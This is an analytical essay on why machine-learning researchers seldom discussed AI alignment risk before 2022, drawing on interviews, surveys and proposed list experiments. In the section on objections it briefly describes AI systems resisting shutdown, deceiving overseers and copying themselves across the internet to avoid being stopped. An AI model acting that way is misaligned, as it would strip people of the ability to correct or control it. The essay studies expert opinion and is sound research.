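The minimums are calculated from the other rows. If 55 people called the alignment argument valid and 58 called it invalid, but only 95 responded, at least 55 + 58 − 95 = 18 did both. Some may have changed their minds, while others may have accepted that systems would miss their designers' intentions but denied that this was dangerous.

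Support for the alignment argument was between 39% and 58%, depending on whether we include people who called it both valid and invalid. The lower figure excludes them and represents at most 37 people. For instrumental incentives, the range is 44% to 60%.

Among the 68 academics who responded to both arguments, 44% called both valid at some point. If accepting one were unrelated to accepting the other, we would expect about 0.58 × 0.60 = 35%, so the two views were somewhat correlated.

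These figures show that researchers did not generally find the arguments absurd when they heard them, or share the conclusion.

### The objections

A common response to the alignment argument was that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI. The team put a fairly mixed set of remarks in this category. In the talk, Gates doubted that progress would be enough, given who was building these systems and what their goals were. People who expect a problem to be solved in the normal course of work have little reason to write about it, even if they think it is real.

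Others said that engineers would test systems before releasing them and fix whatever went wrong. Most technology becomes safe this way, but only because people can correct a system after a mistake. If the instrumental incentives argument is right, a system with the wrong goal will resist correction, and Gates concluded that we may get only one attempt. Whether testing and fixing answers the first argument therefore depends partly on whether the second is right.

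Some interviewees pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. People constantly pursue goals that others dislike, and civilisation survives, so perhaps badly aligned machines would do no worse. Gates replied that most humans have much less power than a very advanced AI would, and that people resemble one another more than they would resemble a machine, because they share a biology and much of their culture. A related objection was that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. That is reasonable for small errors, but whether an error stays small depends on how much power the system has.

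Researchers most often objected to the instrumental incentives argument by saying that designers would not write objectives that created such incentives, or that humans or other AI systems would keep watch. Gates summarized the first group as saying that "reward functions don't work this way" or would not in future. Their objection reflects confidence that designers will choose objectives well, which proponents of the alignment argument deny. It is compatible with the claim that a system with a badly chosen objective would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

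The reply about oversight is also weaker if systems can deceive. Gates favoured human oversight but warned that an AI could outthink and mislead its overseer. Some people expected that they could physically stop a dangerous system. Gates answered that a system able to reason as well as a human might anticipate this and copy itself elsewhere on the internet.

One interviewee had a more technical doubt about language models. GPT-3 could take on many personalities because it had learned from text by a huge number of people. The interviewee questioned how well a personality that wanted to kill all the humans could carry out a plan when the same model also contained all the others. This objection would have less force against a system that developers had trained to pursue a single goal consistently.

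Gates was "quite sympathetic" to another objection, that nobody can predict how advanced systems will fail until those systems are closer. Researchers in the 1950s who worried about AI would have made little progress because they knew nothing about deep learning. Gates agreed that waiting probably makes sense if advanced AI is 300 years away. A researcher with this view can accept both arguments and still leave them out of a paper on GPT-3, as the scope explanation predicts.

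Seventeen people said misuse of AI was a bigger problem than misalignment, and eleven said advanced AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and Gates thought this had influenced some of the comparisons. Seven interviewees said they would need to know what kind of system people were going to build before they could work on making it safe.

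Most of these objections identify a specific flaw or a competing priority, and people made them to an interviewer who evidently disagreed, which is good evidence that much of the scepticism was sincere. The objections are less useful for explaining what the same people had published. If someone first heard an argument in February 2022 and thought of an objection five minutes later, that objection can't be why they ignored the subject in 2021.

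### How much of this was new to them

Most interviewees (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates said that even those who had heard of alignment could not necessarily define it. Very few people knew the details of the two arguments, Gates added, and the material was often "quite new to them". Six people did mention paperclips, a reference to Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the world into paperclips because its objective is to make as many as possible.

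Of the 55 people who called the argument for AI alignment valid, 30 had not heard of AI alignment. It's hard to see how they could have been suppressing a worry about a problem they had never encountered, though they might have met the same idea under another name, perhaps in a film or in Russell's story about King Midas.

That leaves 25 people who accepted the argument and may have known about it already. Three of them were already working on alignment, and all three accepted both arguments. The remaining 22, or 23% of the sample, had probably heard of the problem and agreed that it was real, but weren't working on it. If many researchers were privately worried about alignment and kept quiet to protect their reputations, most of them should be in this group. Some of the 22 may have been indifferent until Gates made the case, so fewer than 22 had probably been hiding a worry.

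Other answers also suggest that people were forming opinions as they talked. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports that 24 of 58 people said they had changed their minds about something during the interview, 22 said they had not, and 12 gave ambiguous answers. The 41% who said yes is too high for all 97, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the other 39 had changed their minds, the share would be 25%.

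At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. People who said they had changed their minds during the interview were more likely to report a lasting effect.

The email had no question about which way people's beliefs had moved, so we can't conclude that Gates had converted half the sample. Among those who had called the alignment argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Some sceptics may have become less sceptical, while others may have just found the discussion interesting or understood better why they disagreed.

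The replies about work fit the unfamiliarity explanation better. Almost all of the 12 people who had done something new had never heard of AI alignment before the interview. One conversation with a postdoctoral fellow could have given them a new idea, but it would not have made acting any safer if they had been worried for years and afraid to act.

Unfamiliarity still doesn't account for much of the disagreement. Of the people who hadn't heard of alignment, 30 (about 53%) accepted the alignment argument on first hearing, compared with about 63% of those who had heard of it. With groups of roughly 57 and 39, a difference of ten points has a standard error of about ten points, so it could easily be chance. Unfamiliarity may explain why the newcomers who accepted the argument hadn't written about alignment, but it doesn't explain why many people who already knew of the subject rejected the argument.

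### Researchers closest to language models

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) are especially relevant because most writing about large-model risk in 2021 was about language models. The table shows, by field, how many interviewees never called each argument valid. Gates's team took the fields from the researchers' websites and Google Scholar profiles, and one person could belong to several.

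| Field | Never accepted alignment argument | Never accepted incentives argument | People who answered on incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | 58% | 45% | 11 |
| Computer vision | 57% | 47% | 19 |
| Mathematics or theory | 56% | 44% | 16 |
| Deep learning | 35% | 32% | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 30% | 42% | 19 |
| Near-term safety and related | 18% | 29% | 17 |
| Inference | 12% | 22% | 9 |

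More than 80% of the NLP researchers who answered both questions rejected at least one argument. None of them expected very general AI within 50 years, and they were less likely than others to say the interview had changed their minds. This looks like sincere scepticism among the people who knew language models best. Bender and her co-authors had given them a reason for it by arguing that these models don't understand language.

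But with only 11 people, one different answer would have moved the figure for the incentives argument by nine points. Gates called the data on fields "way more chaotic" than the rest and distrusted most of it. The NLP researchers were more interested in working on alignment than those in any other field, although only six of them answered that question. In the separate 2022 survey of computational linguists, more than a third thought that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. The interviews give some reason to think that language researchers were more sceptical than others about these two arguments, but not that they were unconcerned about AI.

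Gates's team also found that people at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a rank correlation of 0.37 among 67 people, *p* = 0.002). But the team tested several hundred pairs of variables without correcting for the number of tests, so we would expect about one result this strong by chance. If the correlation is real, researchers at leading departments may hear more about alignment, or feel secure enough to take an unusual position.

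### Accepting the problem without working on it

Gates asked some researchers whether they would work on alignment, or what would lead them to. Of the 55 who responded, 13 were potentially interested and three were already working on it. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or need a more specific research question or some incentive. Gates wrote that researchers found the field "somewhat pre-paradigmatic", meaning that people in it had not yet agreed on the questions or how to approach them.

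Those who declined mostly said the problem was not theirs to solve, since they had other interests, skills and priorities. Some wanted to see examples in current systems first, and others felt too far from the forefront of AI to contribute. One person had tried long-term safety research and found it depressing without a community doing the same work. Interviewees also mentioned careers and funding. Most of these reasons would apply to any unfamiliar branch of research.

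Accepting the alignment argument made almost no difference to whether researchers would work on alignment. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 68% of those who had called the argument valid said they would not, as did 69% of those who had not called it valid. This is what we would expect if people choose research topics mainly by what they know how to do. Gates came to a similar view, suggesting that people thought they were being asked whether they could fit a related project into their existing research.

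The interviewees' later behaviour makes even this answer hard to interpret. None of the 13 who expressed interest reported doing anything new in their work, while a quarter of those who said no and replied to the follow-up reported that they had. The groups are so small that this difference could be a coincidence, but saying yes to a friendly interviewer was evidently a poor predictor of what people did next.

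Interest in alignment work was more clearly connected to timelines. Nobody who thought very general AI would never arrive was interested, and people who expected such AI later were less interested than those who expected it sooner. The three people already working on alignment all expected it within 50 years. These results support the scope explanation.

### How the interviewer affected the answers

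Gates adapted the questions to each person, which improved the conversations but made the statistics less reliable. For example, Gates didn't present either of the two arguments to Duvenaud, because he already shared the concern behind them. Gates also often skipped the question about alignment work with people who thought advanced AI was impossible or rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. Among those who said such AI would never arrive, 76% have no classified answer to that question, compared with 38% of those who said it would. The figure of 13 out of 55 therefore probably overstates the interest Gates would have found by asking everyone.

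One member of the team did most of the labelling. Gates helped and occasionally corrected the labels, but did not check them systematically. Both knew the purpose of the study. Borderline remarks such as "maybe, but we'd fix it" could have been labelled either way. Eighty-three people agreed to share anonymised transcripts, so other researchers can check or redo the labels.

Gates also argued the case. Gates accompanied the question about timelines with a short speech on how far AI had advanced in ten years and how much money and talent was going into it, and often rebutted objections. The team published the results on the *AI Risk Discussions website* and, according to an announcement of the site, wanted people to be able to forward it to technical AI researchers.

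In these conditions people may agree out of politeness, or say they have changed their minds because the interviewer seems to want them to. That would make the 55 who called each argument valid, and the 24 who changed their minds, look more persuaded than they were. It would also make the remaining scepticism more credible, because forty people spent most of an hour with someone making the case for alignment and never called the argument valid.

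The interviewer's effect on the reputational explanation is less clear. Someone who had been afraid to discuss loss of control should have felt safer with an interviewer who took it seriously. But after Gates explained the arguments, a concern that a person had held for years would sound much like one they had just formed.

### Whether knowing the arguments causes concern

Severin Field's 2025 survey drew on these interviews. Field transcribed 42 of them, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, and turned the most common ones into nine statements for people to rate. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 (about 10%) responded.

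The respondents least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned. Field asked, for instance, about "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among respondents who knew the concept fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

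The relationship is weak, though. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Squaring that correlation shows that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the belief.

A small group of professional safety researchers could have produced a correlation of this size on their own. They made up 9% of the sample, and many came from a fellowship in AI safety that Field was also part of. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.6 and everyone else about 3.3, a gap of 1.7. Suppose they also scored 2.5 points higher on familiarity, and that familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3. (These two numbers are assumptions, while Field reports a standard deviation of about 1.2 for agreement.) If familiarity and concern were completely unrelated within each group, the correlation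 across the whole sample would still be

0.09 × 0.91 × 2.5 × (−1.7) / (1.3 × 1.2) ≈ −0.22

This is almost exactly what Field found. It doesn't prove that the safety researchers were responsible for the correlation, but the correlation doesn't show whether learning the vocabulary would make an ordinary machine learning researcher more worried, because even outside that group the concern may have come before the vocabulary.

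In Field's survey, 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, while 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% believed something close to the idea without being familiar with the term.

Field also ran a small experiment to test more directly whether reading can cause concern. Participants read one of four short texts, assigned at random: an excerpt from Russell on alignment, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly on average, but the change was too small to distinguish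 from chance, and the texts had similar effects.

Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. But the result does suggest that a few minutes' reading will not make many sceptics worry. Gates spent up to an hour with each person and could answer their objections, which may be why so many reported changing their minds. They may also have been more willing to say so to Gates than to a web form. The follow-up emails about lasting effects, five months later, reduce this concern only a little, because Gates was still the one asking.

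## Testing directly for reputational pressure

Gates and Field both looked at whether the arguments could make researchers worry. Neither tested whether researchers who were already worried kept quiet to protect their reputations, and most of the evidence on that so far also fits other explanations. More direct evidence could come from researchers' own admissions, answers that change when researchers are anonymous, false beliefs about what colleagues think, or drafts and reviews.

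### What would count as direct evidence

The clearest evidence would be researchers saying that they cut a worry from a paper because they feared how people would react. A convincing report would describe a particular paper or occasion. Someone who says that everybody in the field is afraid to talk about extinction is offering a theory about other people. Even honest reports would probably understate how often researchers kept quiet, since some may also be afraid to admit that they held back.

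Comparing anonymous answers with named ones could reveal concealment even if nobody admitted to it. If researchers give higher probabilities of catastrophe when nobody can identify them, something about being identified is holding them back. That may not be reluctance to voice concern about AI risk, since some people would be embarrassed to put their name to a hasty guess about anything.

If researchers misjudged their colleagues, a silence about AI risk could last without anyone enforcing it, because each worried researcher would expect a hostile reaction that would never have come.

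Drafts and reviews could show whether the hostility was real. If a reviewer calls a draft's passage on loss of control science fiction and the authors then delete it, that clearly supports the reputational explanation. If the passage disappears between versions without any such comment, the authors may have needed the space.

### A survey that asked researchers about each other

The nearest thing to a direct test from 2022 is the NLP Community Metasurvey, in which 36% of respondents thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing what they thought and what they believed their colleagues thought. One of their reasons for asking both is close to the reputational explanation. They suggested that a junior researcher may avoid an important topic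 after concluding that the community doesn't value it and "it would be hard to get past review".

From May to June 2022, the NLP Community Metasurvey asked respondents whether they agreed, weakly agreed, weakly disagreed or disagreed with each of 32 statements. The team left out a neutral answer because they wanted people to pick a side. Each section ended with meta-questions, in which respondents predicted what percentage of their colleagues would agree with each statement. They chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the team averaged the predictions using the midpoint of each range.

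The target group was everyone who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. That came to 6,323 people, of whom 327, or about 5%, completed the survey. The team had advertised on Twitter and mailing lists and handed out stickers at a conference. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the association's members. About three-quarters of respondents followed the field on Twitter, so they may have known more than most researchers about what their colleagues were arguing over.

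Michael, Holtzman and their co-authors later published the results at the association's annual conference as *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023). The table gives some of the predictions and answers from that version. The first four statements are the ones on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and major risks, and the last three come from other parts of the survey.

| Statement (shortened) | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
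|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| Decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
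| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| NLP researchers should make more use of insights from other sciences | 53% | 82% |

The last three rows show that the method can detect false beliefs about colleagues. Researchers greatly overestimated their colleagues' faith in scaling, and underestimated both their interest in other sciences and how critical they were of the field. Michael et al. suggested that the critics might not be voicing their views in public.

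Language researchers in 2022 were divided on both the statement about catastrophe and the one about the priority of AGI. On average, their predictions of how many would agree were one point too high on catastrophe and two points too low on AGI. If there had been pluralistic ignorance about catastrophe, many would have agreed with the statement but few would have expected others to.

### How good the predictions were

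The close match on AGI does not necessarily show that respondents knew their colleagues' views. A respondent who had no idea what colleagues thought might choose the middle range, which counts as 50%, and be wrong by only seven or eight points. Michael's team acknowledges that uncertain people may tend to choose answers near the middle.

That can't fully explain the 37% prediction on catastrophe, but the prediction may have been accurate partly by luck. The average prediction was at least 35% for all 32 statements, and between 35% and 38% for nine of them, including the one on catastrophe. Actual agreement with those nine ranged from 30% to 51%. Respondents apparently guessed a figure in the high thirties for almost anything that sounded like a minority opinion, and that figure happened to be right for catastrophe. Even so, they did not underestimate their colleagues' concern, as they would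 have if there had been pluralistic ignorance.

Individual predictions were much less accurate than the average predictions. When Michael's team grouped respondents by how confident they were in their predictions, even the most accurate group was wrong by an average of 18.5 percentage points across the survey. Those who called themselves completely confident did worst, at 20.9 points. Some of this error comes from the wide ranges, but many respondents must have misjudged their colleagues in one direction or the other.

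An average over everyone could also hide a mistake that only worried researchers make. Suppose the 36% who thought a catastrophe plausible guessed that 27% would agree, and the other 64% guessed 43%. The overall average would be

0.36 × 27% + 0.64 × 43% ≈ 37%

which matches the real result, although the worried group has underestimated its own size by nine points. This is possible but not very likely, because people more often overestimate how many others share their opinions.

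The statement about catastrophe also covers more than loss of control. Some respondents called it ridiculous because nobody would give an AI the "big red button". Others thought a mistake by a minor warning system could cause a catastrophe if two countries were already close to war. Several said the comparison to nuclear war was too extreme and that they would have agreed with something milder. The survey therefore can't rule out that researchers misjudged how many colleagues feared losing control of AI in particular.

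The answers may also not have been fully candid. Michael and colleagues describe them as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior", since people may choose an answer to support a camp they identify with. But there is little sign that respondents were uncomfortable. They could choose "prefer not to say", "insufficiently informed" or "question is ill-posed", and these three options together made up less than 20% of the answers to each statement. The most common of the three was "insufficiently informed". Because respondents were promised anonymity, this shows only that they were willing to answer questions about the topic in private.

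### Why accurate beliefs can still leave people afraid

A researcher can know exactly what colleagues think and still have good reason to keep quiet, because a paper usually has to get past several reviewers. If 36% of the field finds an AI catastrophe plausible and three reviewers are drawn at random, the chance that at least one does not is 1 − 0.36³, or about 95%.

Most reviewers who disagreed with one paragraph would probably not punish the paper for it. But suppose a third of them would lower their score. Each reviewer then has about a 21% chance of doing so, and the chance that at least one of three does is 1 − 0.79³, or about 51%. The one-third is invented, but the example shows that an author could have an accurate picture of the field and still decide that the paragraph wasn't worth the risk.

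For the claim that AGI should be a priority, which 58% accepted, the same calculation gives about 36%. Holding the majority view helps, but an author who needs every reviewer's support may still be nervous.

An average is also a poor guide to the views of the people who matter most to a particular researcher. A doctoral student depends on a supervisor, a hiring committee and perhaps a dozen senior people in the same subfield. The meta-questions covered all 6,323 people in the target group, so a student could have answered them perfectly while knowing that their own supervisor scoffed at talk of extinction.

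Finally, respondents predicted whether colleagues would agree with a statement, not how they would react to seeing it in a paper. A reviewer may think catastrophe plausible but still want any mention of it removed from a paper on machine translation, or think it implausible but be glad that someone is discussing it. To measure whether researchers expected to be penalized for discussing the risk, Michael's team would have needed a different meta-question, such as "What share of reviewers would mark a paper down for discussing this risk?"

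The survey is therefore evidence against one version of the reputational explanation, in which researchers keep quiet because they wrongly believe they are alone. It is little evidence against the version in which they correctly believe that many colleagues disagree with them. That kind of silence may be harder to change, because publishing survey results can reassure only researchers who overestimate how many colleagues disagree.

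### The same paper before and after review

The metasurvey itself discusses catastrophic risk and went through peer review, and both the preprint and the reviewed version are public. In the 2022 preprint, Michael's team wrote several paragraphs about the questions on AGI and catastrophe. They cited Bostrom's book and two well-known papers on AI safety, and said that the field might need to discuss such risks more deeply.

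In the conference version, the main text covers only selected results, and an appendix discusses every question. The concern about catastrophe is still in the main text and concerns about AGI are still in the abstract, so if reviewers objected to the subject, they didn't get it removed.

The preprint's introduction gives three examples of the harm that false beliefs about colleagues can do. The conference version keeps only two, omitting the junior researcher who avoids a topic for fear of reviewers.

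This example is limited evidence, because it had nothing specifically to do with AI risk and the team was shortening the whole paper. But it shows how little we can learn from comparing drafts without knowing why the authors made the changes. If researchers had cut paragraphs on loss of control from a hundred papers, that would be suggestive, but we would still need the reviews and the authors' explanations to interpret it.

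This paper is also about opinions, so it could report that 36% of researchers found a catastrophe plausible without endorsing their view. Researchers who write that their own model might lead to a catastrophe take a bigger risk with their reputation.

### Testimony about silence

Gates's interviews are a natural place to look for researchers who kept quiet out of fear. Gates's invitation included sample questions, including one about which views of AI people would like their colleagues to hold. Researchers who had wished for years that their colleagues would take loss of control seriously had a very good opportunity to say so.

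Gates recommended an essay on how the machine learning field works, *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, and said that its section on incentives "rhymes with the type of things interviewees would sometimes say". This doesn't show how many interviewees said such things, and incentives are not quite the same as stigma. A doctoral student who needs three papers to graduate may avoid alignment because results come slowly, as they would avoid any slow subject. That could explain why the student never starts a project on alignment, but it is a poor explanation for leaving a paragraph on risk out of a paper, since the paragraph would take only an afternoon to write.

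In *Interviews*, Gates's team lists the main reasons for declining alignment work, and disapproval from colleagues is not among them. We would expect to see it there if it were a major reason, but the question was about changing one's research, and people might give different reasons for not mentioning a worry.

The interview setting should have encouraged candour. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), released with the first 11 transcripts, Gates argued that interviewees' openness depends strongly on their relationship with the interviewer. Gates thought it helped if the interviewer was friendly, knew the field and had some academic status. But Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors invited took part, and people who are afraid to discuss their opinions may be especially likely to ignore an email from a stranger.

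Interviewees were mostly relaxed about what happened to their words afterwards. Gates first announced that the transcripts of the other 86 interviews would not become public, but 83 of the 97 interviewees later agreed to share anonymised transcripts, so at least 72 of those 86 must have said yes. Two people, Duvenaud and the computer scientist Michael Littman, let Gates publish their interviews under their names. Gates doesn't say how many people had that option, so the drop from 83 to two isn't clear evidence that anonymity mattered a great deal.

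Readers of the first 11 transcripts could easily misjudge how many informed people were staying silent. After reading them, one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that many AI researchers were well aware of the arguments and that, in the commenter's experience, many had read at least part of Bostrom's book. Gates replied that five of the 11 interviewees had been chosen individually and had thought about alignment an unusual amount.

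Outside the interviews, several researchers have written about the silence under their own names or in memoirs, and it helps to separate what they report about themselves from what they believe about others. Duvenaud said he did not publish because the point had come to seem too obvious. *Diary of a Doomer* describes the mockery its author received for repeatedly raising the subject. That is first-hand evidence of a social penalty for speaking up, but not direct evidence about anyone who stayed quiet.

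The *New Scientist* essayist offers both kinds of testimony, first reporting a personal error, that of having once mistaken colleagues' silence for expert judgement. The essayist also claims that the silence had "cultural and historical" causes, which is a theory about other people, though the essayist had plenty of chances to observe them.

Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote the metasurvey, had offered a related theory in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). He argued that language researchers often played down their field's successes in reaction to hype, and that this made it harder to prepare for the possibly enormous effects of future advances. If he was right, some of the social pressure on researchers was about how capable they could say their models were. Researchers who are anxious to avoid hype will hesitate to write about AI systems outwitting their operators, even if nobody disapproves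 of AI safety as such. But Bowman was describing a habit he saw in other people's papers, and he evidently felt able to criticise it in print.

None of these people says that fear made them remove a worry about losing control of AI from a paper. This is only weak evidence against the reputational explanation, because people who publish their opinions under their own names are the least likely to be afraid of doing so. The same problem applies to the well-known researchers who began speaking publicly about extinction in larger numbers from spring 2023. To learn about researchers who are still afraid, a survey has to let them answer without risking their reputations.

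### Two ways to measure concealment

Social scientists can test for this with a *list experiment*. They divide respondents at random into two groups and give the first a list of ordinary statements, such as "I reviewed more than ten papers last year" and "I have changed institutions since my doctorate". Respondents report only how many of the statements are true of them, not which ones. The second group gets the same list with one sensitive statement added, such as "I have left a worry about losing control of AI out of a paper because of how others might react."

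Suppose 1,000 researchers take part, 500 in each group, and the first list has four statements. The first group reports an average of 1.9 true statements and the second group 2.1. Because the groups are random, the ordinary statements should contribute about the same to both averages, and the difference comes from the sensitive one:

2.1 − 1.9 = 0.2

About 20% of researchers have therefore left out such a worry, although nobody can tell which ones. If only 8% of a comparable group admits to it when asked directly, many people are probably hiding it even in an anonymous survey.

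This protection makes the estimate imprecise, because the answers about reviewing and changing jobs add noise. If the number of true statements has a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.06. The true share could then easily be anywhere between 8% and 32%. The table shows the margin of error for samples the size of those in the surveys discussed so far.

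| Sample size | Survey of that size | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 327 | NLP Community Metasurvey | ±22 points |
| 738 | AI Impacts, 2022 | ±14 points |
| 4,260 | University College London, 2024 | ±6 points |

With a sample the size of the metasurvey's, an estimate of 20% would be compatible with nobody having concealed anything. The method also assumes that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people respond to the others, and that they give an honest count. Anyone who truthfully answers "all five" reveals that the sensitive statement is true of them, so the ordinary statements should rarely all be true of the same person.

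The other design randomly assigns half the respondents to be told that nobody will be able to identify them, and the other half that their answers will appear on a public web page under their names. If 48% of the anonymous group and only 30% of the named group give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, being named has lowered the figure by 18 points. With 369 people in each group, half of AI Impacts' 738 respondents, the margin of error would be about 7 points, half that of a list experiment with the same respondents.

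This test is weaker if people in the named group leave. Suppose each group has 500 people, of whom 240 (48%) are worried, and half of the worried people in the named group close the questionnaire when they read about the web page. Of the 380 people left in that group, 120 (32%) are worried. People would seem to have changed their answers when they had actually dropped out. Both reactions could come from fear, so the researchers would need to report how many people left each group and at what point.

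Named respondents might also give lower numbers because they don't want to be held to a rough guess years later. Adding a question on something equally uncertain but less controversial, such as when AI will be able to write a bestseller, would help separate this general caution from fear of speaking about AI risk in particular.

Neither AI Impacts nor Michael's team used either design in 2022. Both promised anonymity to everyone, so they had no named group for comparison. Gates did not vary anonymity at random either. Such an experiment would not have been much harder to run than the ones AI Impacts was already running with logos and payments, or Field's later one, which assigned people different texts to read.

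Both designs measure what researchers hide, but not whether they are right to fear the consequences of speaking openly. A conference could test this by preparing two versions of each paper, identical except for a paragraph on loss of control, and randomly assigning one version to each volunteer reviewer. If the scores were the same, authors who had cut such paragraphs would have been avoiding a penalty that reviewers in the experiment didn't impose.

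## Checking the explanations against events after 2022

Nobody ran those experiments, but after ChatGPT's release it soon became safer for everyone to speak about AI risk. By the summer of 2023, famous scientists and the heads of AI companies were discussing extinction in public, and a doctoral student who raised the subject could point to them.

If fear for their reputations had kept worried researchers quiet, public expressions of worry should have increased after 2022 while worry in anonymous surveys stayed roughly level. If researchers had been sincerely sceptical and then changed their minds, both should have increased. Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers are worried and two of them say so publicly, and that a year later four do. If an anonymous survey still finds 40 worried, the share of worried researchers who speak publicly has doubled, from 5% to 10%. If it finds 80, that share is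 still 5%, and more people are speaking only because more are worried.

### Anonymous answers from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts repeated its survey in October 2023 and December 2024. Almost all of the 2023 questions were identical to the earlier ones, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 round until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 figures below come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

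| Survey | Authors who published in | Response rate | Extinction or disempowerment from AI: median | Mean | Even chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 21% | Not asked | Not asked | 2061 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 17% | 5% | 15.7% | 2060 |
| 2023 | Six venues | 15% | 5% | 16.2% | 2047 |
| 2024 | Six venues | 10% | 10% | 18.3% | 2042 |

ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters on AI safety all appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers' answers about risk hardly changed by October 2023, which suggests that these events had not convinced them that AI was dangerous. The mean probability of extinction or disempowerment rose by half a percentage point. Grace and colleagues report that the mean on the question about humans failing to control AI fell from 20.5% to 19.4%.

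Only 149 people answered the first of these questions in 2022, so the comparison could detect a doubling but not a small change. The true change in the mean could have been anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4.

Answers to the older question, about an "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI, show even less sign of a mass change of mind. The median stayed at 5% in 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, back to its 2016 level. Even if individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, that fall would be more than five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The wider choice of venues is an obvious possible explanation, though Grace and colleagues saw no notable effect on opinion from adding them. It isn't clear why this measure fell while the answers about extinction stayed level, but neither rose in the year when public talk of extinction grew most visibly.

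The median doubled from 5% to 10% in 2024, but as with the earlier jump between two wordings, a small shift in answers can produce that change. Across the three versions of the extinction question that AI Impacts used in both years, the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, and the mean rose from 16.6% to 18.2%.

These increases are a little larger than we would usually expect by chance, but the response rate also fell by a third. If worried researchers had become about 20% more likely to reply than in 2023, relative to other researchers, that alone would produce the four-point rise. AI Impacts also discarded 472 of its 2,052 responses because they came from people it had invited by mistake. Concern among conference authors may have grown slightly by the end of 2024, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

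The least worried researchers barely changed their estimates despite public alarm about AI. In 2022 and 2023, the middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points, most likely from 1% to 20%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%, so at least a quarter of respondents still put the risk at 1% or less two years after ChatGPT.

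### A nearer date for advanced AI

Researchers did change their minds a great deal about timing. The combined forecast for HLMI moved earlier by one year between 2016 and 2022, by thirteen years in the next fourteen months, and by another five years by the end of 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

The scope explanation depends on a change like this, since a researcher who expects dangerous machines in 2042 has less excuse for leaving them to a later paper than one who expects them in 2060. Under the reputational explanation, there is no particular reason for anonymous forecasts to move.

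The answers about Russell's problem changed in a similar way. The share of researchers who thought it less valuable to work on today than other problems fell from 63% in 2016 to 40% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. This growing urgency did not reflect a higher rating of the problem's importance between 2022 and 2023, when the share who called it very important, or among the most important in the field, fell from 58% to 54%.

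The rating could also have improved because the subject became more respectable, if some respondents were thinking of their careers. But the largest fall came before ChatGPT, when the subject had gained much less respectability. Even in 2023, only 31% rated the work as more valuable than other work, so most researchers still had an honest reason to write about something else.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

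The public side of the comparison is harder to measure. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, released its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its introduction, experts were already discussing many risks from AI, but "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe ones, and the organisers kept the statement short to remove that obstacle.

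The organisers evidently believed that some people were more worried than they had said, but that doesn't show what had held those people back. It may have been embarrassment, which lessens when a person signs alongside Nobel and Turing laureates. The obstacle may also have been practical. Two researchers who both fear losing control of AI may disagree about how it would happen, when, and what to do, so each may find several reasons not to sign a long letter.

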